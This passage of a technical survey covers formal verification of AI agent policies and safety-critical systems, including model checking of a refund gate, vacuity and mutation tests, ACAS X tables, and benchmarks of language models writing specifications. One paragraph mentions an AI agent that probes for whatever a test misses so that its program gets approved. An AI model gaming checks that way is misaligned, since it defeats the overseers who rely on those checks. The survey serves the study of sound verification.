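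A very crude rule can reject many safe models. Pérez-Acle used graph search to classify every model with three to five states exactly, and compared the results with a rule that admits a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe model. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

### How often random programs cause trouble

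To find out how common the difficult cases are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for a fixed number of steps missed some of the unsafe ones. The table shows the results for the longest programs.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test missed |
|---|---|
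| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

The test missed two programs across all lengths at 64 steps, and none at 128 steps or more. An unsafe random program nearly always performs its forbidden action early. The Goldbach program, by contrast, passed every test up to a million steps.

Longer tests didn't help with the rule about secrets. The test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, even after 4,096 steps. At the two limits that Pérez-Acle examined in detail, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless output for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so the two outputs differed in length when the test stopped.

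These rates apply to random sequences of instructions, but an AI agent's programs are not random. An agent that wants a program approved may look for whatever the test misses, as the agent that attacked Tether did. Against such an agent, a low failure rate on random programs is weak evidence.

### An incompleteness claim from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different argument to reach a similar-sounding conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behavior above a certain complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million repetitions of "ab" and almost certainly high for a million random letters.

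By Hasan's theorem, when n is large enough, a sound verifier can't prove for any x both that x complies with the policy and that K(x) is greater than n. If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print that x. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, which is much less than n. So x would have a description shorter than n, which contradicts the proven statement that K(x) is greater than n.

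Hasan's proof is valid, but the only obstacle it identifies is proving that a request is complex, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that complexity can't be proved beyond some limit. A gatekeeper only needs to prove that a request complies, not that it is complex. Suppose the rule limits refunds to $100, and a request for $50 comes with a very long message of random letters. The message can make the request arbitrarily complex, but the gatekeeper can still confirm compliance by reading the amount. Hasan's broader conclusion therefore doesn't follow when a program can decide whether a given output complies, as it can here.

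Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This can be useful, but the program that checks the proofs is also a fixed verifier, so it would face the same limit if the broader conclusion were true. Pérez-Acle's result avoids this weakness because it concerns everything a program may ever do. The program that the rulebook misses is a counterexample to the rulebook simply because it complies, so the result needs no claim about complexity.

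## Whether the chosen properties are enough

A gate that refuses every refund satisfies both P1, "no refund before an identity check", and P2, "no second refund". A correct checker will pass it for runs of any length, although it is useless to a customer with a valid claim. The verdict is right, but the fault is in the property set, meaning all the properties the policy was checked against.

A property set can miss what matters in several ways:

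- Nobody thought of the hazard, so no property covers it.
- A formula differs from what its author meant.
- A property passes vacuously, because the situation it describes never arises in the model.
- The model has no variable for the thing that goes wrong, so nobody can write the property.

### Tracing hazards to properties

Engineers usually start by listing hazards, the events that could cause harm. One way to find them is to ask what would happen if each action came too early, twice, not at all, in the wrong amount or to the wrong person. The engineers then note which property covers each hazard and whether the model has the variables to express it.

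| Hazard | Property | Does the model have the variables? |
|---|---|---|
| A refund comes before any identity check | P1 | Yes |
| A customer gets a second refund | P2 | Yes, with the observer |
| A checked customer can't get a refund | None yet | Yes |
| The refund goes to a different, unchecked customer | P3 | Only in the version for several customers |
| The amount is wrong | None | No |

Checking for the third hazard requires only a new property, but checking for the last one requires a bigger model first. A table like this can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. For example, whoever wrote the $100 limit for `orders.refund` was thinking of refunds and forgot store credit. Complaints and incident reports help because they include problems that the designers didn't imagine.

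### Formulas that misstate the intention

Suppose an engineer takes P1 to mean that every refund comes with an identity check, and writes

◇refund → ◇check

where ◇ means "at some point in the run". The formula leaves out the order of the two events. Without its guard on v, the gate will pay an unchecked customer, and yet it satisfies this formula. After the refund r = 1, so the gate permits nothing except identity checks. Model checkers normally apply such formulas to infinite runs, so a check always follows. A correct version of P1 is

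¬refund W check

where W, "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side happens, or forever if it never does.

Language models make mistakes of this kind too. Dantas and colleagues found that models write grammatically valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study they surveyed reported an error rate below 10% for the formulas' meaning on open-ended tasks. They warn that a model checker given a wrong formula can report "no violation" for an unsafe plan. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect translations for 11 of 15 English requirements, and recommends that a person check complex requirements that involve implication, the arrow in the faulty formula above.

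### Vacuous passes

P1 restricts refunds, so it holds automatically for a gate that never makes one. An engineer can detect a vacuous pass like this by checking the statement "there is never a refund". The statement should fail for the correct gate, and the counterexample "check, refund" shows that a refund can occur. It holds for the gate that refuses everything, so P1 held for that gate only because there were no refunds to restrict.

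For a property of the form "whenever A, then B", the engineer can replace B with a condition that is always false and run the checker again. If the property still passes, A never happens, so the original property passed regardless of B.

Assumptions need a similar test. If an engineer tells a solver to consider only refunds that are both under $50 and over $100, no refund qualifies, so every property passes.

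A vacuity warning doesn't require the gate to permit any refunds, so the specification needs another property, P4, which says that the gate permits a refund whenever v = 1 and r = 0. P4 doesn't require the agent to ever request one. The correct gate satisfies P4, and the gate that refuses everything violates it in state (1,0).

### Planting faults in the refund gate

Mutation is a test of the properties themselves. An engineer plants one small fault at a time in the policy and counts how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, violate at least one property. Here are four mutants of the refund gate:

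| Planted fault | P1 and P2 | P1, P2 and P4 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard on v | P1 fails | P1 fails |
| No guard on r | P2 fails | P2 fails |
| Refuses all refunds | Both pass | P4 fails |
| Marks the identity as checked after a failed check | Both pass | All pass |
| Faults detected | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The last mutant goes undetected because the model omits the result of the identity check. In the running code, a customer can fail the check, and a correct gate sets v to 1 only after a success. The model has a single action for the check, which always sets v to 1. The correct gate and the mutant therefore have the same model, with three states and four transitions, so no property of that model can distinguish them. The list of hazards had no row for a failed check either.

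To detect this mutant, the engineer has to split the action into "check succeeded" and "check failed", and add a variable q that becomes 1 only after a success. P1 also has to change from "never v = 0 and r = 1" to "never q = 0 and r = 1", because the faulty gate sets v to 1 and the old form would still pass. The mutant violates the new form with the run "failed check, refund", which brings the score to 4 of 4.

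That score only shows that the properties can detect four faults somebody thought of. A fifth mutant, which refuses every identity check, satisfies every property. No customer reaches v = 1, so there are no refunds, and P4 holds vacuously. Adding a hundred more mutants with missing guards would raise the number of detected faults but wouldn't help detect this one.

### Coverage

Coverage measures which parts of the model the properties depend on. For a small policy, an engineer can reverse each of its decisions in turn and note whether any property fails. The original three-state model has six decisions, two in each reachable state:

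| State (v, r) | If the gate reversed its decision on an identity check | If it reversed its decision on a refund |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | No property fails | P1 fails |
| (1,0) | No property fails | P4 fails |
| (1,1) | No property fails | P2 fails |

The three properties cover every decision about refunds but none about identity checks. Two of the gaps are harmless because the customer loses nothing when the policy refuses a repeated check. The gap in (0,0) lets the fifth mutant pass. Adding the property that some run reaches a refund closes this gap.

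Coverage can find faults that nobody planted, but someone still has to judge which gaps matter. It is also limited to what the model contains. A gate that pays $500 for a $50 order would satisfy every property so far, and the coverage table has no cell for this fault because the model doesn't include amounts.

### Properties that compare runs

Confidentiality needs a different kind of property. Suppose a stranger asks the customer-service agent about an account under a certain e-mail address. The agent replies "identity not confirmed" if the account exists and "no such account" if it doesn't. Neither reply contains any account data, and neither run looks wrong on its own. But a stranger who knows what the two replies mean can find out who is a customer.

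The violation only becomes visible when someone compares two runs. Let in(π) be everything a stranger sends during run π, and out(π) everything the stranger receives. The requirement is that for all runs π and π′,

in(π) = in(π′) → out(π) = out(π′)

whatever secrets the company's database contains in each. Researchers call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties, and this one is a form of noninterference, meaning that the secrets don't affect what the stranger sees.

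An ordinary checker can test this property on two copies of the model side by side. Both copies receive the same requests but may hold different secrets, and the checker searches for a state in which their replies differ. In the example, it would return a pair of runs, one with the account and one without. This search is much larger, because a model with a million states can have up to a trillion pairs of states.

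Refusing more requests can violate a property like this, although it never makes the refund gate violate P1 or P2. For example, if the gate refuses customers whom the company has secretly flagged for fraud, the refusal reveals the flag to them. The model also needs the right variables. If looking up an existing account takes longer, the delay reveals that the account exists, just as the two replies do, but a model without a clock can't represent the delay.

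Tether's labels count any data the agent has read as data it used. This avoids the comparison and is simpler to check, but it causes some false alarms.

### When the reference tables fail

When a property fails, it is sometimes unclear whether the policy or the property is wrong, as with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For each encounter with another aircraft, the system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. It looks up the advisory in one of five tables, depending on the previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The designers calculated the tables with Markov decision processes, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

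The tables take up so much memory that researchers have approximated them with 45 small neural networks, and these networks became a standard test for verification tools. The 2017 work on the Reluplex solver proposed ten properties and verified them on some of the networks. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the networks in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* and found that they matched the tables on 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" states, but on only 57–70% of the states that call for a turn.

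Boniol and colleagues therefore checked the tables themselves. They encoded each one as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. This cut a table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB without changing any advisories, although it dropped the underlying costs. To check a property, their program looks for a state that meets the property's conditions but has a forbidden advisory in the table.

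One property applies to only one table, so there were 46 checks in all. Ten of them failed:

| Property | Previous advisories for which the table violates it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | Weak right, strong right |
| 7 | Weak left, weak right |

Boniol and colleagues looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and confirmed that all of them were real.

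The paper leaves open whether the tables or the properties should count as the ground truth. The tables are optimal only for the costs and probabilities that went into them, so an error in those inputs could produce bad advice that a simple property would expose. But the properties may be too simple. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and the only tables that violate it are those for an aircraft that already has advice to turn right. A gentler turn may then be enough, in which case the property is too broad. Engineers could investigate by simulating each counterexample twice, once with the table's advice and once with the advice the property requires, and comparing how often the aircraft come too close.

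A property that passes needs the same scrutiny. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh, which all five tables satisfy: if the intruder "is approaching the ownship from behind at a lower speed", the advisory is "clear of conflict". The formula requires the intruder to be almost exactly behind, on nearly the same heading and no faster. Such an aircraft isn't getting any closer, so the formula doesn't express "approaching". The formula also restricts the intruder's direction to a range of 0.01 radians, about half a degree, which probably includes just one of the table's 39 directions. If it had included none, the property would have passed vacuously.

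### How faithfully language models write specifications

Language models now write many specifications, the formal statements of what a program should do or a proof should establish. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions.

A specification can be a valid formula and still mean the wrong thing. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when an agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, the proof language in which Sistla and colleagues proved Tether's theorem. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% were also judged correct in meaning by two language models. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that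 Lean accepted but that did not pass both models, and confirmed 54 as real errors.

One of these errors depends on a convention in Lean's mathematics library. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translated statement is false: the set containing only the zero matrix meets its conditions but does not contain the identity.

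Letting the agent see Lean's error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of well-formed translations from 54 to 203 and the number judged faithful from 45 to 127. It also raised the number that were well-formed but judged unfaithful from 9 to 76.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted in a single attempt, against 21% for GPT-5.2. A further review of their 54 well-formed but rejected translations found real errors in only four. But Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rate is unknown. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

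In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translation systems preserve mistakes. They took 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning, used a language model to make a wrong version of each, and gave both versions to eight translation systems. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be false. The four specialized systems often turned wrong steps into provable statements, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. Goedel, the specialized system that did best on correct steps, did this most often on three of the four datasets. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less.

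One specialized system declared x to be a natural number when it should have been a real number. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so the wrong conclusion followed vacuously. In a policy check, it would also be harmful for a translator to silently correct a mistake in a company's written rule, because the mistake would stay in the document, where nobody would notice it.

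An unfaithful translator could get a perfect score on this benchmark. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could write "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every wrong one, making no detectable error while discarding the content of the steps. A mutation score of 4 of 4 has the same weakness.

Specifications for programs show similar gaps. *VerusEval* (2026) evaluates contracts that language models write for Rust programs. A contract states what a function requires and guarantees. Tests with known inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the programs that the verifier Verus had accepted as meeting their contracts. Of the programs that passed, 63.2% had a contract that was provably equivalent to a reference contract. As with ACAS Xu, a mismatch doesn't establish which side is wrong, because the reference may also contain errors.

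Code that already has a bug is a harder case, because the model may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models wrote specifications for incorrect C programs. The study classified each model's specifications as correct for only about a quarter of the programs. The true share may be higher, because the automatic classification left many cases undecided. For the refund gate, a model might read code that lacks the guard on v and write "refunds are available to any customer who hasn't had one".

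### Ambiguous rules and what review can settle

André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, objects to translating rules from English. Better translators would not fully solve the problem, because English is ambiguous. For this reason, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) requires its system to produce a faithful translation of each statement, not the single authoritative one.

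The rule "no refunds over $100 without a manager's approval" could limit each refund or the total for each customer. Both readings are reasonable, and no checker can determine which one the company meant.

A checker can show people where the readings differ, though. An engineer can write both as formulas and have a solver compare them, as Google's verifier does with two versions of a rule. The solver might return a case where a customer gets a $60 refund on each of two orders without approval. A manager doesn't need to read any logic to decide whether that should be allowed. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* describes a similar process in an AWS product, where users run test cases against the translated rules and refine them. But the comparison covers only the readings somebody wrote down, so if both formulas ignore store credit, the solver will find no difference there.

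Another option is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the original rule. *claimcheck* (2026) tests this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, a third of which contain rewordings that leave the meaning unchanged. Language models that only compared the two versions averaged 80–84% across the categories of cases. For contracts in the programming language Dafny, they disputed 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the cases where the defect was in the requirement. Removing the translation back into English from the paper's full method lowered the score by 3 to 6 points. The score also fell when the translating model could see the original requirement, perhaps because it then read the intended meaning into the formula.

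Automatic review becomes less informative as translators improve. Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens if a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. When 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. When 1% are wrong, only 8% of the rejections are real errors, and a person who has to read every rejection may get used to dismissing them.

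Companies can also write their rules in a restricted form of English from the start. Drechsler (2026) uses this as a middle ground between prose and formulas in *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs*. The properties that language models then generated for chip designs reached about 2.5 times the coverage of those from other methods based on language models.

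Some instructions have no formal version. In CBINEWS, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda notes that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but that a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. A company can make the agent hand such cases to an employee. A checker can verify that handover if the model records which customers are upset, but the agent still has to recognize them.

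## Whether the checked model matches the running system

The refund gate satisfies P1 and P2 in a model with a few variables, but the running system consists of a program, a database and a payment system. If the program tests r and updates it in separate steps, two simultaneous requests can both get through, even though the model satisfies both properties.

The model can also fail to match the world. If a thief passes the identity check with stolen documents, the program sets v to 1 just as the model does, but v = 1 no longer means that the right person is asking for the money. In the 1980s, two critics of program verification argued that no proof can rule out mismatches like these.

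### Smith and Fetzer on the limits of proof

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals, which the station's designers hadn't foreseen. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith asks whether a proof that the station's program was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

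Smith argued that a proof of correctness cannot show that a model matches the world. The proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same simplified model. If that model has no moon, the program can match its specification perfectly and still mistake the moon for missiles. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He argued that logicians have a detailed theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations don't solve this problem because they also run on a model, and a simulated sky without a moon would not trigger the false alarm.

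The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that a proof can establish what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and people know about physical processes only from experience, which never gives certainty.

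Critics replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, that verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. But some of the field's own statements had seemed to promise one. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that all the consequences of running a program follow from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Barwise (1989) quoted this sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* but, as a reader pointed out, left out the phrase "in any given environment". With that phrase, Hoare's claim depends on a description of the environment, which someone has to supply.

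Barwise regards program verification as a kind of applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is informative about a physical object to the extent that the model fits the object, and the evidence for the fit usually comes from experience. The same is true of calculations about bridges and planets. Barwise thinks models of computers fit better than most, because people build computers and understand them well. A computer's surroundings are much harder to model, especially the users, with their beliefs, wishes and mistakes. On this view, Fetzer's objection is correct but rarely important in practice, while the problem Smith raises is a common cause of system failure.

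Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that Fetzer's argument only works against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Every simplifying assumption needs attention, but not necessarily a proof. For example, the developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations the proof doesn't cover, and the kernel's speed. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Paulson doesn't think testing alone would be enough either, and compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

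### Stating the link as assumptions

One way to handle an uncertain link is to write it into the claim. Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, suggests replacing a requirement P with "either the hardware has failed or P". If the proof of this weaker statement is right and P fails anyway, the company knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. The same method works for people, as in "if the operator follows the procedure, then P". Ladkin accepts that it doesn't work for the requirements themselves, which may not express what the users wanted.

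Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, describes a more detailed version called the four-variable model. Here m stands for the facts in the world that the system should respond to, i for the inputs the computer receives, o for its outputs, and c for the effects in the world. Someone then has to show that

NAT(m, c) ∧ IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) → REQ(m, c)

REQ is the requirement, and each of the other four relations is an assumption that a company can test separately. For the refund gate, they might be:

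| Relation | Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| NAT: how the world works | Each account has one holder | Look for shared accounts |
| IN: from the world to the inputs | The identity check returns "verified" only for the account holder | Send testers with false documents |
| SOF: from inputs to outputs | The gate's code behaves like its model | Compare the code with the model |
| OUT: from outputs to the world | The payment system pays exactly once for each approved refund | Compare the gate's log with bank records |

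At Thule, the faulty assumption was IN, because a strong radar echo didn't always come from a missile.

Writing the assumptions down makes them testable, but it can't ensure that the list is complete. In Jackson's example of an elevator, the power can fail, the cable can snap, the floor sensors can stick, and there is no limit to the number of possible faults. He recommends a separate component that detects and responds to faults, so that the program for ordinary service can assume that the equipment works.

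### Comparing a model with code

Refinement is the strictest way to justify the assumption about the code. It requires a function f that turns each state of the running program into a state of the model. For the refund gate, f keeps v and r and discards everything else, such as log entries and timers. An engineer then proves two things:

1. f turns the program's initial state into the model's initial state, (0,0).
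2. Whenever the program takes a step, the model either has a matching step or stays where it is.

A payment in the program has to match a refund in the model. By induction, every run of the program then corresponds to a run of the model. So if no run of the model contains a second refund, no run of the program does either.

The program that tests r and updates it in separate steps fails this test. Two workers, A and B, each test r and find 0. A pays the customer and sets r to 1, which matches the model's refund from (1,0). Then B also pays the customer. The model's gate blocks a refund from (1,1), so B's payment, which loses the money, has no matching step and the proof fails there. If the database tests and sets r in a single operation, the proof succeeds.

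This kind of refinement carries safety properties over to the program, but not P4, the property that the gate permits a refund whenever v = 1 and r = 0. A program that refuses everything would satisfy both refinement conditions. To carry P4 over, the engineer also has to prove that the program permits a refund whenever the model does.

Proofs at this level take a lot of effort. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and Tolmach and Klaus report that its specification took years of expert work. They recommend that, where possible, a translator that follows fixed rules produce the model. Someone can then prove each rule correct once, and fixing a faulty rule fixes every translation that used it. A language model that writes the model from code offers no comparable guarantee.

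Trace validation takes less work. Engineers log what the running program does and check whether each recorded run is also possible in the model. A log in which a payment takes the gate from (1,1) to (1,1) would expose the double refund. But if no two requests overlapped during recording, the log would match the model and the engineers would miss the double refund.

In differential testing, engineers turn the model into a program, give it and the real program the same generated inputs, and compare the results. Like trace validation, this can reveal errors in the model but can't prove it correct.

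### SysMoBench

Language models now write formal models of existing software, but a model that compiles may describe a different system. One research team asked Claude for a TLA+ model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on a shared record. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It ran in the TLC checker but had very little to do with Etcd's code.

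*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this problem. Its eleven systems have between 175 and 5,360 lines of source code each and range from simple operating system locks to the leader election of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. Each generated model goes through four stages. The results below come from a later run with newer models, which the team described in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers.

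| Stage | What the benchmark tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the model is valid TLA+ | Near 100% for most language models |
| Runtime | Whether TLC can execute it without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | Whether it agrees with recorded runs of the real system | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | Whether it satisfies the system's main safety and liveness properties | About 41% on average, from 16% to 81% |

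The averages don't show that scores differed widely between systems. Nearly every language model did well on the simple locks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems.

The team found two recurring errors, both in a model of ZooKeeper that a Claude Sonnet model wrote. In an election, a ZooKeeper server stores the latest vote from each of the other servers, overwriting the previous one. Claude's model instead added each new vote to a set and kept the old one. It therefore reached states that the real system never enters, in which one server has two votes.

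The other error concerned election rounds. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Claude's model combined these steps into a single condition, which blocked any message from a later round, even though servers handle such messages in every real election.

Extra behavior in a model can cause false alarms in a safety check, which an engineer can expose by trying to reproduce the counterexample in the real system. If behavior is missing, the check can pass falsely, because the checker never examines what happens after the blocked step, and nothing in its output would reveal this. The mistake with the votes may cause both problems, since the model has the wrong state in place of the right one.

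AI agents that can read the source code and run tools do much better. The SysMoBench team reports strong results from Claude Code and Codex, and its own agent, Specula, has full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks. These scores show that the language models' earlier failures weren't a fixed limit, but full marks aren't a refinement proof. In one run, the recorded behavior of a lock never included one of its actions, so the benchmark couldn't evaluate that action. The comparison also simplifies some data. For example, it may represent a server's log by only its length and the last entry's term number, which hides differences in earlier entries.

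### Sixteen fixes and sixteen bugs

An imperfect model can still help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report that in 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. After a couple of short prompts, Claude formalized the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events, like the double refund.

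The fixes are good evidence that the method finds real errors at little cost. A programmer can confirm each bug in the toolkit's own code, whether or not the formal model was accurate elsewhere. Showing that no bugs remain would require a formal model that includes everything the code can do. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a language model may write a formal model that omits an error path, or that rules out a function being called again before it finishes, and the proofs would still succeed. The account also doesn't include the number of bugs the formal models missed.

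*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three systems that had proofs about their code, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most were at the boundary between the verified code and the unverified parts around it, such as the code that handles files and network messages, where the real behavior broke an assumption that the proofs relied on. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols. They also built a testing tool for this boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Paulson mentions a similar result for CompCert, the verified C compiler, where another study found bugs only in the unverified parts.

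### ACAS X and continuous motion

Differences between a model and the real system are easier to study in aviation, because the laws of motion are well known. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft, and ACAS Xu, whose tables violated several proposed properties, is the version for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS X calculated its table of advice from a Markov decision process that divides positions and speeds into a grid, although real aircraft move continuously. Checking the decision process would have repeated its approximations, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, built a separate model in which the aircraft follow differential equations.

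ACAS X issues advisories that tell pilots only to change or keep their vertical speed. It is meant to keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always prevents this.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The pilot must accelerate upward at a rate a of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts in level flight, it reaches the required speed after about 3 seconds, and from then on its height gain after t seconds is at least

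25t − 25²/(2a) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

If the other aircraft is flying level at the same height, the two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically before they come within 500 feet horizontally. Reaching that separation takes about 5.6 seconds, so an advisory issued with less time left would not be safe. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the limit becomes 10.6 seconds.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version of this argument in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers every position and speed in the region, every moment, and every way of flying that complies with the advice. It assumes that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed, that both aircraft fly straight when viewed from above, and that the pilot obeys the advice in time. This last assumption can fail too. In 2002, two aircraft collided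 over Überlingen, Germany, after an older collision-avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

The team then compared the safe regions with the real tables, which store scores for 648 billion combinations of values. The comparison took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. Roughly 196 billion of the combinations had no earlier advisory in force, and for about 15 billion of those, the tables gave advice that failed the safety condition even though another advisory would have met it.

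Many of these disagreements are deliberate. To avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out a weaker condition that requires only that a later advisory can still prevent the encounter. Between 32 million and 899 million combinations failed this condition, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

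In one case, the advice created the danger. The aircraft with ACAS X was climbing at 33 feet per second. Another aircraft, 600 feet higher, was descending at 25 feet per second, and the two would pass in 20 seconds. Without any advice, the first aircraft would have climbed 660 feet while the other descended 500, and they would have passed a safe 560 feet apart. But the table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off after climbing about 70 feet, and the other aircraft would pass about 30 feet away unless a later advisory changed this. The ACAS X developers had found the same behavior in simulations and were already correcting it.

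Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a test of the tables, not a verification. It covers only the grid points, whereas the real system interpolates between them, and it assumes that the aircraft's sensors are perfect. A failed condition doesn't always mean danger, because the team proved that the conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary.

### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

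The assumption that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed is strong. In the climb advisory example, if the other pilot also starts climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, the two aircraft may stay at the same height no matter how early the advisory comes.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relax this assumption by treating the encounter as a game. The other pilot may change course or vertical speed within fixed limits. In the basic version, the pilot with ACAS X must choose an acceleration before knowing the other pilot's choice. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot with ACAS X can always avoid a collision.

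The limits can't be removed altogether, because no strategy guarantees escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of complying with the advice is safe, but the game proof shows only that a safe response exists, and the pilot still has to choose it.

### Probabilities known only within limits

Limits of this kind can also replace exact probabilities. The delivery robot's "slow" action passed because its risk of ever crashing was 0.002, compared with a limit of 0.01. That figure assumed that each attempt to cross the yard had a crash probability of exactly 0.001. Suppose the engineers know only that it lies between 0.001 and 0.006, while the probability of staying in the yard is still 0.5. In the worst case, the risk of ever crashing is

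0.006/0.5 = 0.012

The result is now inconclusive. The policy no longer passes, but the checker can't report a violation either, because the risk may be as low as 0.002.

An interval model gives a range for each probability in a Markov decision process. For a fixed policy, the checker replaces the usual sum with its highest possible value:

x_s = max Σ p(s′) · x_s′

The maximum is taken over every choice of p in which each probability lies within its range and the probabilities add up to 1. To find it, the checker gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state.

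For example, suppose the probability of staying in the yard is also uncertain, between 0.45 and 0.55, and that of reaching the goal is between 0.40 and 0.55. The three lower bounds add up to 0.851, leaving 0.149 to assign. The checker first raises the crash probability by 0.005 to its limit of 0.006. It then raises the probability of staying by 0.1 to 0.55, because a robot that stays faces the same risk again. The remaining 0.044 goes to the goal. The worst-case probability of a crash is now 0.006/0.45, or about 0.013.

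The ranges can come from experiments. If the robot crashes once in 800 independent attempts, the observed crash rate is about 0.001, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.006. If the stay probability is fixed at 0.5, the policy passes only if the crash probability is at most 0.005. The engineers would need about 950 attempts with a single crash to bring the upper limit down to 0.005. A pass based on that limit also has 95% confidence.

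Ranges can also cover the space between grid points. If one state of the model stands for a whole patch of the yard, its range must include the crash probability at every position in the patch. A pass then applies to all those positions, but only if someone has justified the range for the whole patch and not just for a few sampled positions. Smaller patches usually allow narrower ranges but add more states to check.

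A probability range can't account for an event that the model leaves out, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of the robot. The test conditions also matter, since 950 crossings in mild weather don't give an upper limit for the crash probability on ice.

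## Identifying the verified artifact and authorising its use

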